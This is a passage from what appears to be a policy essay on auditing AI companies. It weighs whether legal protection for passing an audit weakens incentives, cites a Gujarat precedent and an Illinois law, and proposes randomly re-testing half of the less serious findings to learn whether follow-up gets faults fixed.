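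If passing an audit protected a company in court, companies would have more reason to seek a pass and, once they had one, less reason to look for faults the auditor had missed. A legislature that wants to offer such protection could limit it to the risks the auditor examined, and withdraw it if the company does not fix a fault it knows about.

This is a strong objection to weak audits, but it doesn't show that audits in general are useless. Gujarat's old audits were close to a formality, and the same auditors became far more accurate once their incentives changed. Critics would need to show that AI companies leave as many serious faults unrepaired as they did before they were audited, or that customers take risks the audit reports don't justify.

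It will be hard to tell whether follow-up makes a difference by comparing companies. The Illinois law covers only a handful of developers, and most of them are also subject to the other rules, so there is no good comparison group. Auditors could learn more by comparing findings within each company. They could choose half of the less serious findings at random and tell the company that they will re-test those after 90 days. At the end of the year, they would check all the less serious findings. If the company had fixed many more of the faults it expected the auditors to re-test, this would be good evidence that follow-up makes a difference. Auditors should re-test every serious fault, so those shouldn't be part of the experiment.
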